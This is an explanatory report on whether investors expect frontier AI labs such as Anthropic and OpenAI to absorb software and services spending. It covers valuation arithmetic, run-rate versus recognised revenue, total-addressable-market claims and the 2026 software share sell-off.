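# Whether markets expect AI to take over software and services revenue, and what that means for the valuations of frontier AI labs

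## What does it mean for AI to absorb revenue, and how can prices show that investors expect it?

Businesses and governments buy software and pay outside firms for office work such as IT support, consulting, legal advice and accounting. Companies that develop general AI models now sell systems that do some of the same work, such as writing and repairing programs, reviewing contracts, answering customers and drafting reports. Some investors therefore expect sellers of AI to receive much of the money that now goes to software and service firms.

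That expectation could lower the value of firms that sell software and services and help justify the value of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Investors valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $852 billion in March 2026, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at $965 billion in May. Valuations like these make sense only if revenue grows many times over. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) asks what the labs would have to sell to achieve that growth. Spending on software and services is an obvious possible source of that growth.

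### What each kind of firm sells

Most software revenue comes from subscriptions, and the fee often depends on how many of the customer's employees have an account, or "seat". A company that pays $50 a month for each of 200 salespeople spends $120,000 a year. If AI lets 120 people do the same selling, the bill drops to $72,000, even though the company still uses the program. *The Catalyst Behind the Recent Market Volatility*, a note from the investment firm William Blair, identifies this as the weakness of seat-based pricing and predicts that charges based on usage or results will hold up better.

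Services revenue mostly pays for labour. IT service firms build and maintain systems, outsourcers take over functions such as payroll or call centres, and consultants, lawyers and accountants sell advice and documents. Many bill by the hour or by the number of staff they assign, so they earn less revenue when the work takes less time. A firm that charges a fixed price keeps the saving, at least until the client renegotiates.

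A frontier lab mainly sells access to its models. Peterson groups this access into subscriptions, business seats and usage through an API, which lets a customer's own programs send requests to a model. The lab meters usage in tokens, pieces of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes, while a standard team seat costs $20 a month on a yearly plan. An AI agent that reads a body of code, edits it and tests the result calls the model many times, so the customer's bill grows with the amount of work rather than the number of employees. In that respect, a lab bills more like a service firm than a software vendor,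 though Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, carries industry code 7372, which US regulators use for prepackaged software.

### Where the money can go

Suppose a company cancels a $100 monthly software subscription and has an AI system do the same job for $30. The software vendor loses $100 and the AI seller gains $30. That $30 is absorbed revenue, money that would have gone to a software or services firm but goes to an AI seller instead. The remaining $70 leaves the market because the work got cheaper. The customer may keep it as profit, use it to cut its own prices, or spend it on something unrelated.

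Suppose the same company also starts paying $20 a month for AI to translate all its product manuals, a job it never paid anyone to do before. The AI seller's revenue rises to $50, but $20 of that is new spending and only $30 came out of the software budget. An observer who looked at only one firm's books could therefore credit the AI seller with the vendor's whole $100 loss, or assume that software firms had lost all of the AI seller's $50.

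*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) distinguishes substitution, in which AI supplies much of the benefit that customers pay for, from compression, in which the service survives but becomes cheaper to produce, so prices and margins can fall. An accounting firm that cuts a $100 fee to $70 and keeps the client has experienced compression. Of the original $100, AI sellers receive only what the firm pays for its AI tools. The paper also describes bundling, in which a larger product includes a function that a firm used to sell separately, and re-intermediation, in which an AI assistant searches and chooses for the customer, so the firm loses direct contact with them.

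How much revenue AI labs gain also depends on how the customer replaces the software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes several ways to do it. A customer might use a general AI subscription for a narrow task, have coding agents build a private tool, or adapt a free public program. Spending could then move to model access, hosting and maintenance. But the paper notes that software written by AI need not use AI when it runs. If a company spends $200 on model usage to build a tool that replaces a $100 monthly subscription, the vendor loses $1,200 a year, while the lab earns $200 once, plus the price of any model usage for later repairs. A customer that could credibly build its own tool can also bargain down the vendor's price, so the vendor loses revenue and no lab gains any.

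A vendor may also keep its customer, add AI features and pay a lab $15 of each $100 it collects. Its revenue has not fallen, but it keeps less of it. Adding the vendor's revenue to the lab's counts that $15 twice.

### From future cash to today's price

A share is a claim on the cash a company will generate for its owners in future years. Investors value a future dollar less than a present one because they could invest the present one and because the future one might never arrive. The yearly return they require, called the discount rate, is used to convert future money into present value. At a discount rate of 8%, $108 due in one year is worth $100 today, and $108 due in two years is worth about $92.60. As the economist John Cochrane wrote, "asset prices should equal expected discounted cashflows" (Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*).

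When cash flow grows at the same rate forever, each year's present value is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the endless sum reduces to a short formula:

**price = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)**

The formula works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate. Damodaran's *Getting Closure in Valuation* further limits permanent growth to the growth rate of the economy, since the company would otherwise outgrow the economy that contains it. For a company growing faster than that, such as a frontier lab, analysts need to forecast cash flow year by year until growth stabilizes, and use the formula only for the years after.

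A hypothetical software firm will make $5 million in profit next year, reinvest $1 million of it to grow, and have $4 million of cash left for investors. Investors require an 8% annual return and expect the cash to grow 4% a year, so the firm is worth 4 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $100 million. If profit stayed at $5 million a year forever and the firm paid all of it out, the firm would be worth 5 / 0.08, or $62.5 million. The $37.5 million difference is the growth premium, the part of the firm's value that depends on growth. AnalystPrep's *The Present Value of Growth Opportunities (PVGO)*, a page for finance students, makes the same split and notes that growth adds value only when the reinvested money earns more than it costs.

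Suppose that news about AI leads investors to expect growth of 3% instead of 4%. The price falls by 20%, to $80 million (4 / 0.05), and the growth premium shrinks by more than half, to $17.5 million, before the firm has lost any customers. Share prices could therefore reflect absorption years before company accounts do.

The price also falls to exactly $80 million if investors still expect 4% growth but now require a 9% return, perhaps because the firm's future has become harder to predict. The growth premium is then $24.4 million, because the higher discount rate also lowers the value of present profits. An analyst can't tell from the price alone whether expected growth fell or the required return rose, and one who keeps using 8% will attribute the whole fall to lower expected growth. News about AI can plausibly change both inputs at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Software Valuations*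 (2026), an investment bank's guide, lists growth, margins, discount rates and the choice of multiples as places where AI may enter a valuation.

### Run rates and revenue multiples

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company put it above $47 billion in May 2026. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the results.

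Recognised revenue is what accounting rules let a company book for service it has already delivered. It can differ widely from the run rate without either figure being wrong. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts recognised revenue at just over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion at a yearly pace, compared with a run rate above $65 billion in July. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports recognised revenue of about $17 billion for that quarter. That is $68 billion at a yearly pace, compared with a run rate that Sacra estimates at $80 billion at the end of October. The gap largely reflects growth, because quarterly revenue covers three months while a run rate uses only the latest weeks. It therefore narrowed as growth slowed. A run rate also assumes that those weeks will repeat all year, which customers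 who pay by usage have not necessarily promised. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, cautions that run rate is not a standard accounting measure and that some companies annualise bookings instead of revenue.

A company's revenue multiple, its market value divided by its yearly revenue, depends on which revenue figure is used. At a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic's multiple was about 20 on its May run rate, 51 on its first-quarter recognised revenue of $4.7 billion multiplied by four, and 210 on the $4.6 billion it recognised in all of 2025. Peterson calculates a multiple of 35.5 for OpenAI on its run rate but warns against comparing it directly with Anthropic's, partly because the labs may record sales through cloud platforms differently. If a customer pays $100 through a platform that keeps $20, one lab may record $100 in revenue and another $80.

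A firm's revenue multiple is its price divided by next year's revenue. Under the price formula, this equals its cash margin divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If the invented firm will have revenue of $20 million next year, its $4 million of cash is a 20% margin, and its multiple is 0.20 / (0.08 − 0.04), or 5. A lower multiple can therefore mean that investors expect thinner margins or slower growth, or that they require a higher return.

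### Several markets, several ingredients

Investors' bets on absorption are spread across several markets. Shares in software and service firms trade daily, and they fell sharply in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that J.P. Morgan put the loss for software alone at about $2 trillion. Chipmakers earn money when labs and cloud companies build data centres, whether or not the eventual users cancel any software. In private funding rounds, a few investors negotiate a price with the lab every few months. Peterson explains that the headline valuation can mislead because those investors may hold preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack. Some of them also profit from selling computing to the lab. Anthropic has had a public share price only since its listing in November 2026.

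These markets can move in opposite directions. Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* reports that shares of Accenture, Gartner, Microsoft, Salesforce and Shopify all fell in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's funding round implied a value of $852 billion on the last day of that quarter. Absorption would produce that pattern, but the same pattern would appear if software spending disappeared and the labs found new customers for new work. Investment in AI could fail even as AI destroys all software, if competition made AI so cheap that it displaced software but earned its sellers little. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) instead describes prices that imply both outcomes as contradictory.

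Value also does not move from one market to the other dollar for dollar. In the cancelled subscription example, a vendor with a 30% profit margin loses $30 of profit, while an AI seller with a 20% margin earns $6 on the $30 it receives. If investors pay the same price for each dollar of profit at both firms, software shareholders lose five times what the AI seller's shareholders gain.

All of these prices depend on the discount rate as well as expected cash flow. Cochrane compared US share prices from 1947 to 2009 with returns and dividend growth over the following 15 years. High prices relative to dividends preceded low returns, but not faster dividend growth. He concluded that swings in the market's price-dividend ratio corresponded to changes in the discount rate. This finding concerns the whole market, where one firm's gain can offset another's loss, so a fall in software shares could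 still reflect lower expected revenue. But a general change in investors' appetite for risk is the first explanation to exclude. Cochrane (2015) conceded on his blog that these facts cannot settle whether such changes are a sensible response to risk or a matter of mood.

Demand for insurance may also raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote to a Federal Reserve economist's specification, models households that fear losing their income to AI and buy AI shares as partial insurance. In the model, a 1% yearly chance of a sudden displacement that halves the household's share of consumption leads AI shares to trade at roughly twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. The result depends on assumed numbers, but the underlying logic, that people may pay extra for a share because of when it pays off, is sound.

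Comparing firms removes some of these influences, because a change in investor mood that affects all shares cancels out. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use, which they measured through a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by about 0.6 percentage points a week. That gap could be a reward for bearing risk, or investors could be revising their views of whose cash flows AI will raise or displace. The gap was wider around the release of leading models, which supports the second explanation, but more than half of it remained without the release weeks.

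An event study measures how share prices react to news over a few days. Researchers pick a date when news about AI arrived, estimate how each share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and treat the gap between the estimate and the actual move as the effect of the news. If investors expect AI to absorb revenue, shares in firms whose revenue depends on the affected work should fall most. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied this method to news about AI agents that modernise old computer systems. Around 24 February 2026, shares in the eight vendors that service such systems hardly moved on average, while shares in the sixteen financial firms that rely on the systems fell. With so few companies, the result is weak evidence about any firm's revenue, but it goes against the simple prediction that the vendors' shares would fall most.

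## Why do some investors expect AI to take software and services spending, and how much is at stake?

### Selling the finished work

A customer who uses an accounting program still has to complete the tax return and answer for mistakes, while an accountant delivers the finished return. In April 2024 the venture capital firm Foundation Capital predicted in *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* that AI would let software companies sell the finished return too. The title reverses "software as a service", the industry's term for programs that customers rent by subscription.

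The prediction interested investors because companies spend far more on people than on software. Foundation Capital compared the $35 billion a year that Salesforce, a leading seller of sales software, took in with the $1.1 trillion that companies worldwide spent on sales and marketing salaries. A start-up whose AI finds prospects, writes to them and books the meetings can compete for part of that salary budget as well as for Salesforce's customers. In October 2024, Foundation Capital's *A System of Agents brings service as software to life*, by Joanne Chen and Jaya Gupta, advised founders to seek money from salary budgets, since a customer could treat AI that completes a whole task as a personnel cost.

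The venture firm Madrona also made the case in *Service as Software*, and analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, expected the change to reach companies in every industry. By March 2026, Julien Bek of Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, was promoting a more pointed version of the argument. Sequoia Capital's *Services* gives the example of a company that pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books, and says the next great company will just close the books for its customers. Bek warned founders that anyone who sells a tool is competing with the AI labs, because the next version of Claude might do what the tool does. A company that sells completed work benefits when models improve, because its own costs fall.

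Bek's winning company is therefore a customer of the labs. If start-ups like that capture service budgets, the labs receive only what the start-ups pay for model access, unless the labs sell finished work themselves. They have taken steps towards this. In March, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) noted that OpenAI had set up a healthcare and life sciences business with its own sales teams, and that Anthropic had hired account executives for healthcare, insurance and the federal government. He concluded that the labs were turning into platforms.

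All of these investors stood to gain if founders and customers believed them. Foundation Capital's first essay promotes several of the firm's own holdings, including Wizia, which automates sales e-mails, and AirMDR, which sells a virtual security analyst. It ends by inviting founders to get in touch. Sequoia owns part of Sierra, whose AI answers customer-service requests, and helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, so it could profit whether the money went to start-ups or to Anthropic. These stakes do not make the thesis wrong, and investors have some reason to examine the beliefs they put money behind. But the essays' examples come from promising start-ups, and their figures are for budgets that AI might reach rather than spending that has already moved.

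The investors also disagree about how much software will survive. Foundation Capital expected subscriptions to persist in many markets alongside AI that does the work. Two years later, Activant, another investment firm, published *Software is Dead* (2026).

### How the money would move

A software vendor that charges by the seat loses revenue when AI lets a customer employ fewer people, but it can also charge for other things. Intercom sells customer-service software by the seat and charges an extra $0.99 each time its AI resolves a question (Chen and Gupta, 2024). Suppose a customer drops 80 seats that cost $50 a month each, so the vendor loses $48,000 a year. At Intercom's price, the vendor's AI would have to resolve about 48,500 questions a year, or 930 a week, to recover that revenue, and the vendor would also have to pay for the computing.

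Headcount may not fall. Company payments matched with employment records show that AI adoption goes along with hiring growth, especially at firms that use AI heavily. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI, but it is evidence against a general fall in software seats so far.

Customers may also cancel a subscription and have coding agents build a replacement. This is plausible partly because AI is used most for coding. Bek said software engineering made up more than half of all use of AI tools, while every other profession still accounted for less than 10%. Foundation Capital's *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, a review of the thesis after its first year, described the cost of building simple features such as autocomplete and summaries as close to zero.

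But a subscription pays for maintenance as well as for writing the code. The vendor fixes faults, closes security holes and updates the program when tax rules change, and it spreads the cost over all its customers. If maintenance costs $1 million a year, a vendor with 1,000 customers needs $1,000 from each. Even if AI cut the cost by 90%, a company that maintained the whole program alone would pay $100,000. Building its own software makes sense for a company that needs only a small part of the program, or one whose subscription bill is already very large. Tunguz argues that buyers pay for trust more than for features, and that they find it a burden to assemble separate products.

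A customer might instead keep the program but stop using it directly. Sales software, for example, is a system of record, where a company keeps its official version of some set of facts. Today a salesperson types in notes after a call and marks a deal as 80% likely to close, often too optimistically. In Chen and Gupta's proposal, an AI agent reads the emails and call transcripts, notices that the buyer's finance chief has joined the conversation, decides what to do next, and then updates the record. The same agent can work across the sales, billing and support programs.

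The vendor would then be left with a database. Employees would no longer learn to use the vendor's software, and the agent would hold rules such as who may approve a discount. ProductGeeks' *The Enterprise software loop* quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as expecting much of this "business logic" to move to a layer of agents. A database is easier to replace than a program that hundreds of employees know how to use, so the vendor would lose bargaining power first and revenue later. *AI Advantage for Startups* (Tunguz, 2024) suggested that start-ups could use AI services to change how a customer works and so dislodge an established vendor.

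This argument's weak point is that an agent can't read or change the official record unless the vendor's system lets it. The vendor can charge for each request, restrict outside agents, or offer its own agent with the customer's permissions and history already built in. If agents consult the record more often than employees did, a vendor that charges for usage could even earn more. The outcome depends on whether customers can move their data out cheaply and whether large customers will tolerate restrictions on records they regard as their own.

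The most money is at stake when AI replaces the people who do the work. Bek advised founders to begin with work that companies already outsource. These companies accept that outsiders can do the job, have a budget for it, and are used to paying for a result. Switching suppliers is also easier than reorganising a department. Crosby, a legal start-up, for example, began with confidentiality agreements, which are short, fairly standard, and often drafted by outside lawyers. Sierra charges $5 for each customer-service request it resolves, compared with a benchmark of $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026).

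This only works if AI can do enough of the job. Bek separates "intelligence", which means following rules, even complicated ones, from "judgement", which takes experience and taste. He considers medical billing mostly intelligence and management consulting mostly judgement. He expects the boundary to shift as AI systems collect examples of good judgement, but his main evidence comes from software, where a test can often show at once whether the work is right. A client can't test a tax position or a legal clause so quickly. Someone has to check it and accept liability, and a seller of finished work has to pay for that, much as a service firm does.

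AI can also earn some revenue without taking it from existing providers. Bek points out that the United States lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand grew. AI that fills those vacancies does not take money from an accounting firm. In his clearer example, procurement, companies negotiate seriously with only their biggest suppliers, because employing people to bargain with the rest would cost too much. AI that does this bargaining takes on work with, in his words, "no budget line to justify, no incumbent to displace", so the spending on it is new.

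### Three pools of spending

Software is the smallest of the spending pools. In October 2025, the research firm Gartner projected that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software and about $1.9 trillion on IT services in 2026. The services figure is consistent with an older Gartner forecast, quoted by Foundation Capital, that spending on IT services would grow from $1.5 trillion in 2024 to $2.3 trillion in 2028. Steady growth of about 11% a year between those points would also give roughly $1.9 trillion in 2026.

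Wages are harder to add up because "knowledge work" has no agreed definition. Foundation Capital put worldwide salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources at $2.3 trillion. Sales and marketing account for $1.1 trillion of that, and software engineering for nearly $1 trillion. The figure leaves out lawyers, accountants, managers and most clerical staff, so it is a low estimate of pay for office work.

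| Spending included | Approximate amount a year | What AI would have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.4 trillion | Programs, or the need for them |
| Software and IT services | $3.3 trillion | Also the firms that build and run systems |
| Software, IT services and pay in four job groups | $5.6 trillion | Also much of companies' own office staff |

The last row counts some money twice, because IT service firms spend much of their revenue on engineers, whose pay may also appear in the salary total. It also combines a 2026 forecast with 2024 salary estimates. The figure therefore shows the rough scale of spending but is too imprecise for calculating market share.

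Foundation Capital's own total of $4.6 trillion has similar problems. The firm added its $2.3 trillion of salaries to $2.3 trillion of outsourced services, which it said included both IT services and business process services, such as payroll and data entry. But in the Gartner forecast it cites, IT services alone reach $2.3 trillion, and only in 2028. Business process services would add another $303 billion by 2027. So the total is too low by the firm's own definitions, and it adds a forecast for 2028 to salaries people were already earning. The same essay quotes a much smaller number from Gartner, which expected AI to bring $28 billion into the business process market over four years.

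Outsourced professional work adds more. Bek listed ten fields worth a combined $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, ranging from routine legal work at $20 billion to $25 billion to management consulting at $300 billion to $400 billion. Some figures cover only the United States, others have no stated geography, and part of the total overlaps with IT services. More than a quarter of the total is consulting, for which he named no promising start-up because the work is mostly judgement. Another $200 billion is supply chain and procurement, where he recommends starting with work that nobody does today. Without those two fields, the total is between $640 billion and $800 billion.

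Bek's best-known claim is that six dollars are spent on services for every dollar spent on software. Applying that ratio to Gartner's software forecast implies more than $8 trillion of services spending, over four times Gartner's figure for IT services. The ratio must therefore include a great deal of work outside IT, but Bek does not say which work. It supports the undisputed point that labour budgets are larger than software budgets, but it is little evidence of how much of that labour AI could do.

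### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026, two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every customer in its market, so it is a ceiling and not a forecast. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the plans, said Anthropic had counted all the work that AI models could complete. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the result is so large because this method counts human labour rather than software spending.

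Anthropic's market, at about $30 trillion, would be more than twelve times the $2.4 trillion in revenue that 191 listed US technology companies took in last year, and about nine times the combined Gartner forecast for software and IT services. World output is around $120 trillion a year. If workers receive roughly half of it as pay, wages worldwide total about $60 trillion, including the pay of farmers, builders and nurses, and Anthropic's market would equal half of that. A market of that size is hard to reach from office work in its present form. It is easier to reach if AI becomes able to do a much broader range of work, or if the total includes new work that nobody pays for today.

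Anthropic was following the example of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and claimed a market of $28.5 trillion before its own listing in June 2026. AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion of that, according to a report quoted by the blogger DSHR (2026) in *Portents Of Doom*. The two companies are presumably counting much of the same work. They can't both win all of it, and OpenAI and Google want it too.

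Other companies had already stretched the definition of their markets. Before its 2019 listing, Uber estimated its market at $6 trillion by counting every mile that people travel by private car or public transport. WeWork, which rents out office space, claimed a $3 trillion market ahead of a share offering that it later abandoned. Dina notes that SpaceX's market estimate did not keep its share price up.

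The investment newsletter writer Fred Hickey called Anthropic's estimate of its market absurd and compared it with US output of $32.5 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic sells worldwide, not only in the US. The valuation scholar Aswath Damodaran objects to market-size estimates more generally. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he calls them a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. He had already valued SpaceX, and he regards the bankers' $22 trillion AI market as fiction.

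Bordoloi (2026), in *Anthropic $30 Trillion Value for AI*, objects to Anthropic's method more than to its $30 trillion figure. Companies have usually measured an existing industry, such as business software, and then estimated the share they could win, whereas Anthropic is measuring what people earn. Bordoloi thinks AI could eventually be worth that much, but rejects the assumption that human labour is a ready market for AI.

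Investors have a reasonable case for looking beyond existing industries. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that anyone who estimated AI's market when ChatGPT appeared by comparing it with earlier software or mobile companies would have badly underestimated its growth. If a lab can do work that no program could do before, current software spending does not limit its revenue. But this does not show that total pay is the right limit instead.

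Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, offered a different defence to Nolan. He expects professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's products, contracts and current customers. He conceded that small investors are more likely to take it literally. Serious investors, he thought, would pay more attention to the company's reported goal of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That would be less than 1% of the claimed market, but about 6% of world spending on software and IT services, which is a more useful measure of its size.

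Brunicki's defence is plausible, but if professionals ignore the number, it can't justify a price, and if small investors believe it, it may mislead them. Damodaran has also pointed out that to take revenue from the wage budget, AI companies would have to replace entire jobs rather than sell tools. If they succeeded, half of white-collar workers would lose their jobs, as The Decoder reported. He worries about the harm to society. It would also be a problem for investors, because governments might tax or restrict a business that grew this way, and people who lose their pay buy less.

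### Why a dollar of wages may bring in only cents

Estimating the market for AI from current wages overstates it if the work becomes cheaper when AI does it, as it usually will. Customers have little reason to switch unless AI is cheaper, and competition between AI sellers pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

Suppose a company pays an analyst $40 an hour, and a report takes two and a half hours to write, so it costs $100. The company then has an AI model do the writing. The model reads 500,000 tokens of source material and writes 50,000 tokens of notes, drafts and corrections. At the prices Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, the reading costs $2 and the writing $1. The analyst spends half an hour checking the result, which costs $20. The report now costs $23 instead of $100. The company saves $80 in wages and pays the lab $3, a little under four cents for each dollar of wages saved.

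A lab with no serious competitor could charge much more, up to nearly $80 in this case. A start-up that sells finished work can also charge more than the model costs it. Sierra collects 25 cents for each dollar of the human benchmark, but it must pay for model access, sales, support and software. If a fifth of its price went to a lab, the lab would get five cents. To collect the whole 25 cents, the lab would have to sell the service itself and pay those other costs.

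According to Anthropic's October prospectus, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude through a business contract but does not write code (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That is under $900 a year, or at most 1% of a $90,000 salary. If Claude does a tenth of that employee's work, Anthropic receives at most ten cents per dollar of the labour, and if Claude does a third, at most three cents. An AI company can therefore earn less per dollar of labour as its models become more capable, unless its price rises with the amount of work they do.

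Data on actual spending support the same conclusion. The finance newsletter writer Linas disputed Bek's essay by citing evidence that companies spend $0.03 on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. That evidence concerns freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked what businesses using Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, paid to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and to model providers such as OpenAI. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, according to a summary in Ramp's *AI's first substitution*.

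The three-cent ratio probably does not hold generally. Freelance jobs such as writing a post or designing a logo are short and well defined, so a model can do them with few tokens, and a client can end them without paying severance. The decline also starts about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of it. If some businesses cut freelancers for other reasons, the ratio understates what AI companies earn when AI does replace someone.

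In programming, by contrast, companies are willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for AI that writes code, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), who estimates that technology companies together pay Anthropic $3 billion to $4 billion a month. If $200,000 of usage lets a company avoid hiring two engineers who would cost $200,000 each, the lab earns 50 cents for each dollar of wages saved. But if the company spends the $200,000 to get more software from the engineers it already has, it saves no wages, and all of the lab's revenue is new spending.

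The labs' potential revenue depends heavily on how much they collect for each dollar of salary that AI replaces. If AI did all the work behind the $2.3 trillion of salaries in Foundation Capital's four job groups, labs would receive $69 billion a year at three cents on the dollar and $575 billion at 25 cents. Falling AI prices would push revenue toward the low end unless customers used far more AI. To reach $200 billion in sales from displaced wages alone, Anthropic would have to replace $800 billion of pay at 25 cents on the dollar, or about $6.7 trillion at three cents.

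## Did software share prices in 2026 show that investors expected AI to take the revenue?

Software companies lost about a quarter of their market value in the first months of 2026, and many investors blamed AI. The sector had recovered by October, though some of the best-known firms then fell again. These price movements are good evidence that investors worried about software firms' future income, but much weaker evidence that they expected AI labs to take that income.

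### The sell-off

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, in January. According to Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026), the agent can build simple apps, edit files on the user's computer and sort data, and by 18 January its success had pushed software shares down. On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plug-ins that automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks.

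The heaviest selling came the next Tuesday. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). LegalZoom lost 19.7%. RELX lost 14% and Wolters Kluwer about 13%; both also sell legal research. The advertising group Omnicom lost 11.2%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 0.84%, so the decline in the wider market explains little of these losses. Several of the hardest-hit companies sold products similar to the plug-ins, as the absorption thesis predicts.

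Some details fit this explanation less well. Nvidia, whose chips the labs need, fell 2.8% that day, although it ought to gain if the labs are about to take over other firms' revenue. Thomson Reuters was also already in trouble. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* reports that the company's shares had lost almost half their value in 52 weeks and that National Bank of Canada had cut its target price from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week. According to the same article, the threat is to the company's tools for automating legal work, a major focus of its growth plans, more than to its database. Investors could therefore have removed much of the growth premium without expecting any law firm to cancel Westlaw.

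Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and a new coding assistant from OpenAI added to the pressure later that week, partly because OpenAI advertised its tool for documents and presentations as well as programming. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* puts the loss in market value over six straight days of falls at $830 billion. Dubach reports that by then IGV, a fund that holds US software shares, was 32% below its September peak, and hedge funds had made $24 billion from short selling (selling borrowed shares and buying them back at a lower price). Dubach credits the investment bank Jefferies with the episode's nickname, the "SaaSpocalypse", from "software as a service".

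Investors also sold shares in companies that the new products hardly threatened. In mid-February OpenAI approved several consumer insurance apps for ChatGPT, and shares in corporate insurance brokers fell steeply. The fund manager CCLA (2026) pointed out that the apps covered home and car policies, while the brokers arrange complex commercial cover. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products such as DocuSign and Salesforce, and the head of Thomson Reuters appeared on a customer panel at the event. Shares in Thomson Reuters then rose 11% and those in RELX 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette. If investors had sold because they expected Anthropic to replace these firms, some evidently changed their minds when they heard that it wanted to supply them.

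*US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index, which includes the consulting firm Accenture, fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April. Other reports give different numbers because they start from different dates. CCLA had the index down 20% for the year on 16 March, and *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (Market Traders Daily, 2026) had it down 25.5% after a 2.6% drop in one day. Most of the fall came early. IGV had already touched $79.65 in February, and its price on 13 April was only about a dollar lower.

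### The Citrini scenario and two replies

On 22 February Citrini Research, a publisher of investment research, posted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an imaginary memo from June 2028 that its preface calls "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, coding agents can copy the core of a mid-sized software product within weeks. A customer tells its vendor that it may replace the product with OpenAI's help, and gets a 30% discount on renewal. Large companies then cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licences with ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows. ServiceNow's shares fall 18% in October 2026. Vendors respond by dismissing staff and buying AI, the dismissed workers spend less, and the damage spreads. By June 2028 US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak.

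The story contained no new data, yet software shares dropped on the next trading day. Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* identifies Alap Shah, the story's co-author, as managing partner of Lotus Technology Management. Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028?* (2026) mentioned the viral story and a 30% fall in the software index in the same headline. The story can't have caused the 30% fall, because most of the fall had happened weeks before anyone read it.

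For the labs, the most interesting part of the scenario is how much of the lost wages goes to AI sellers. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. AI sellers therefore gain $15 million from $30 million of lost wages, or 50 cents on the dollar. That is far above the three cents in the freelance data and twice what Sierra charges relative to the cost of a human agent. At three cents on the dollar, the same layoffs would bring AI sellers less than $1 million.

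Two days later Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that the share of Americans using AI at work every day had been fairly stable. He expected adoption to follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows as the remaining users gain less. He argued that if companies tried to automate office work quickly, demand for computing would push up its price, and companies would keep their workers once computing cost more than they did. He also argued that output can't boom while total demand collapses, because somebody must be buying the output.

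The evidence on daily use is weaker than it looks, because a survey of people counts someone who asks one question and someone who leaves ten agents running as one user each. The point about computing costs is stronger, and those costs limit the labs' revenue as well as the damage to workers. But Flight was answering the claim that AI would wreck the economy, and his argument about total demand doesn't show that software vendors are safe. They could lose a third of their revenue even if the economy grows well.

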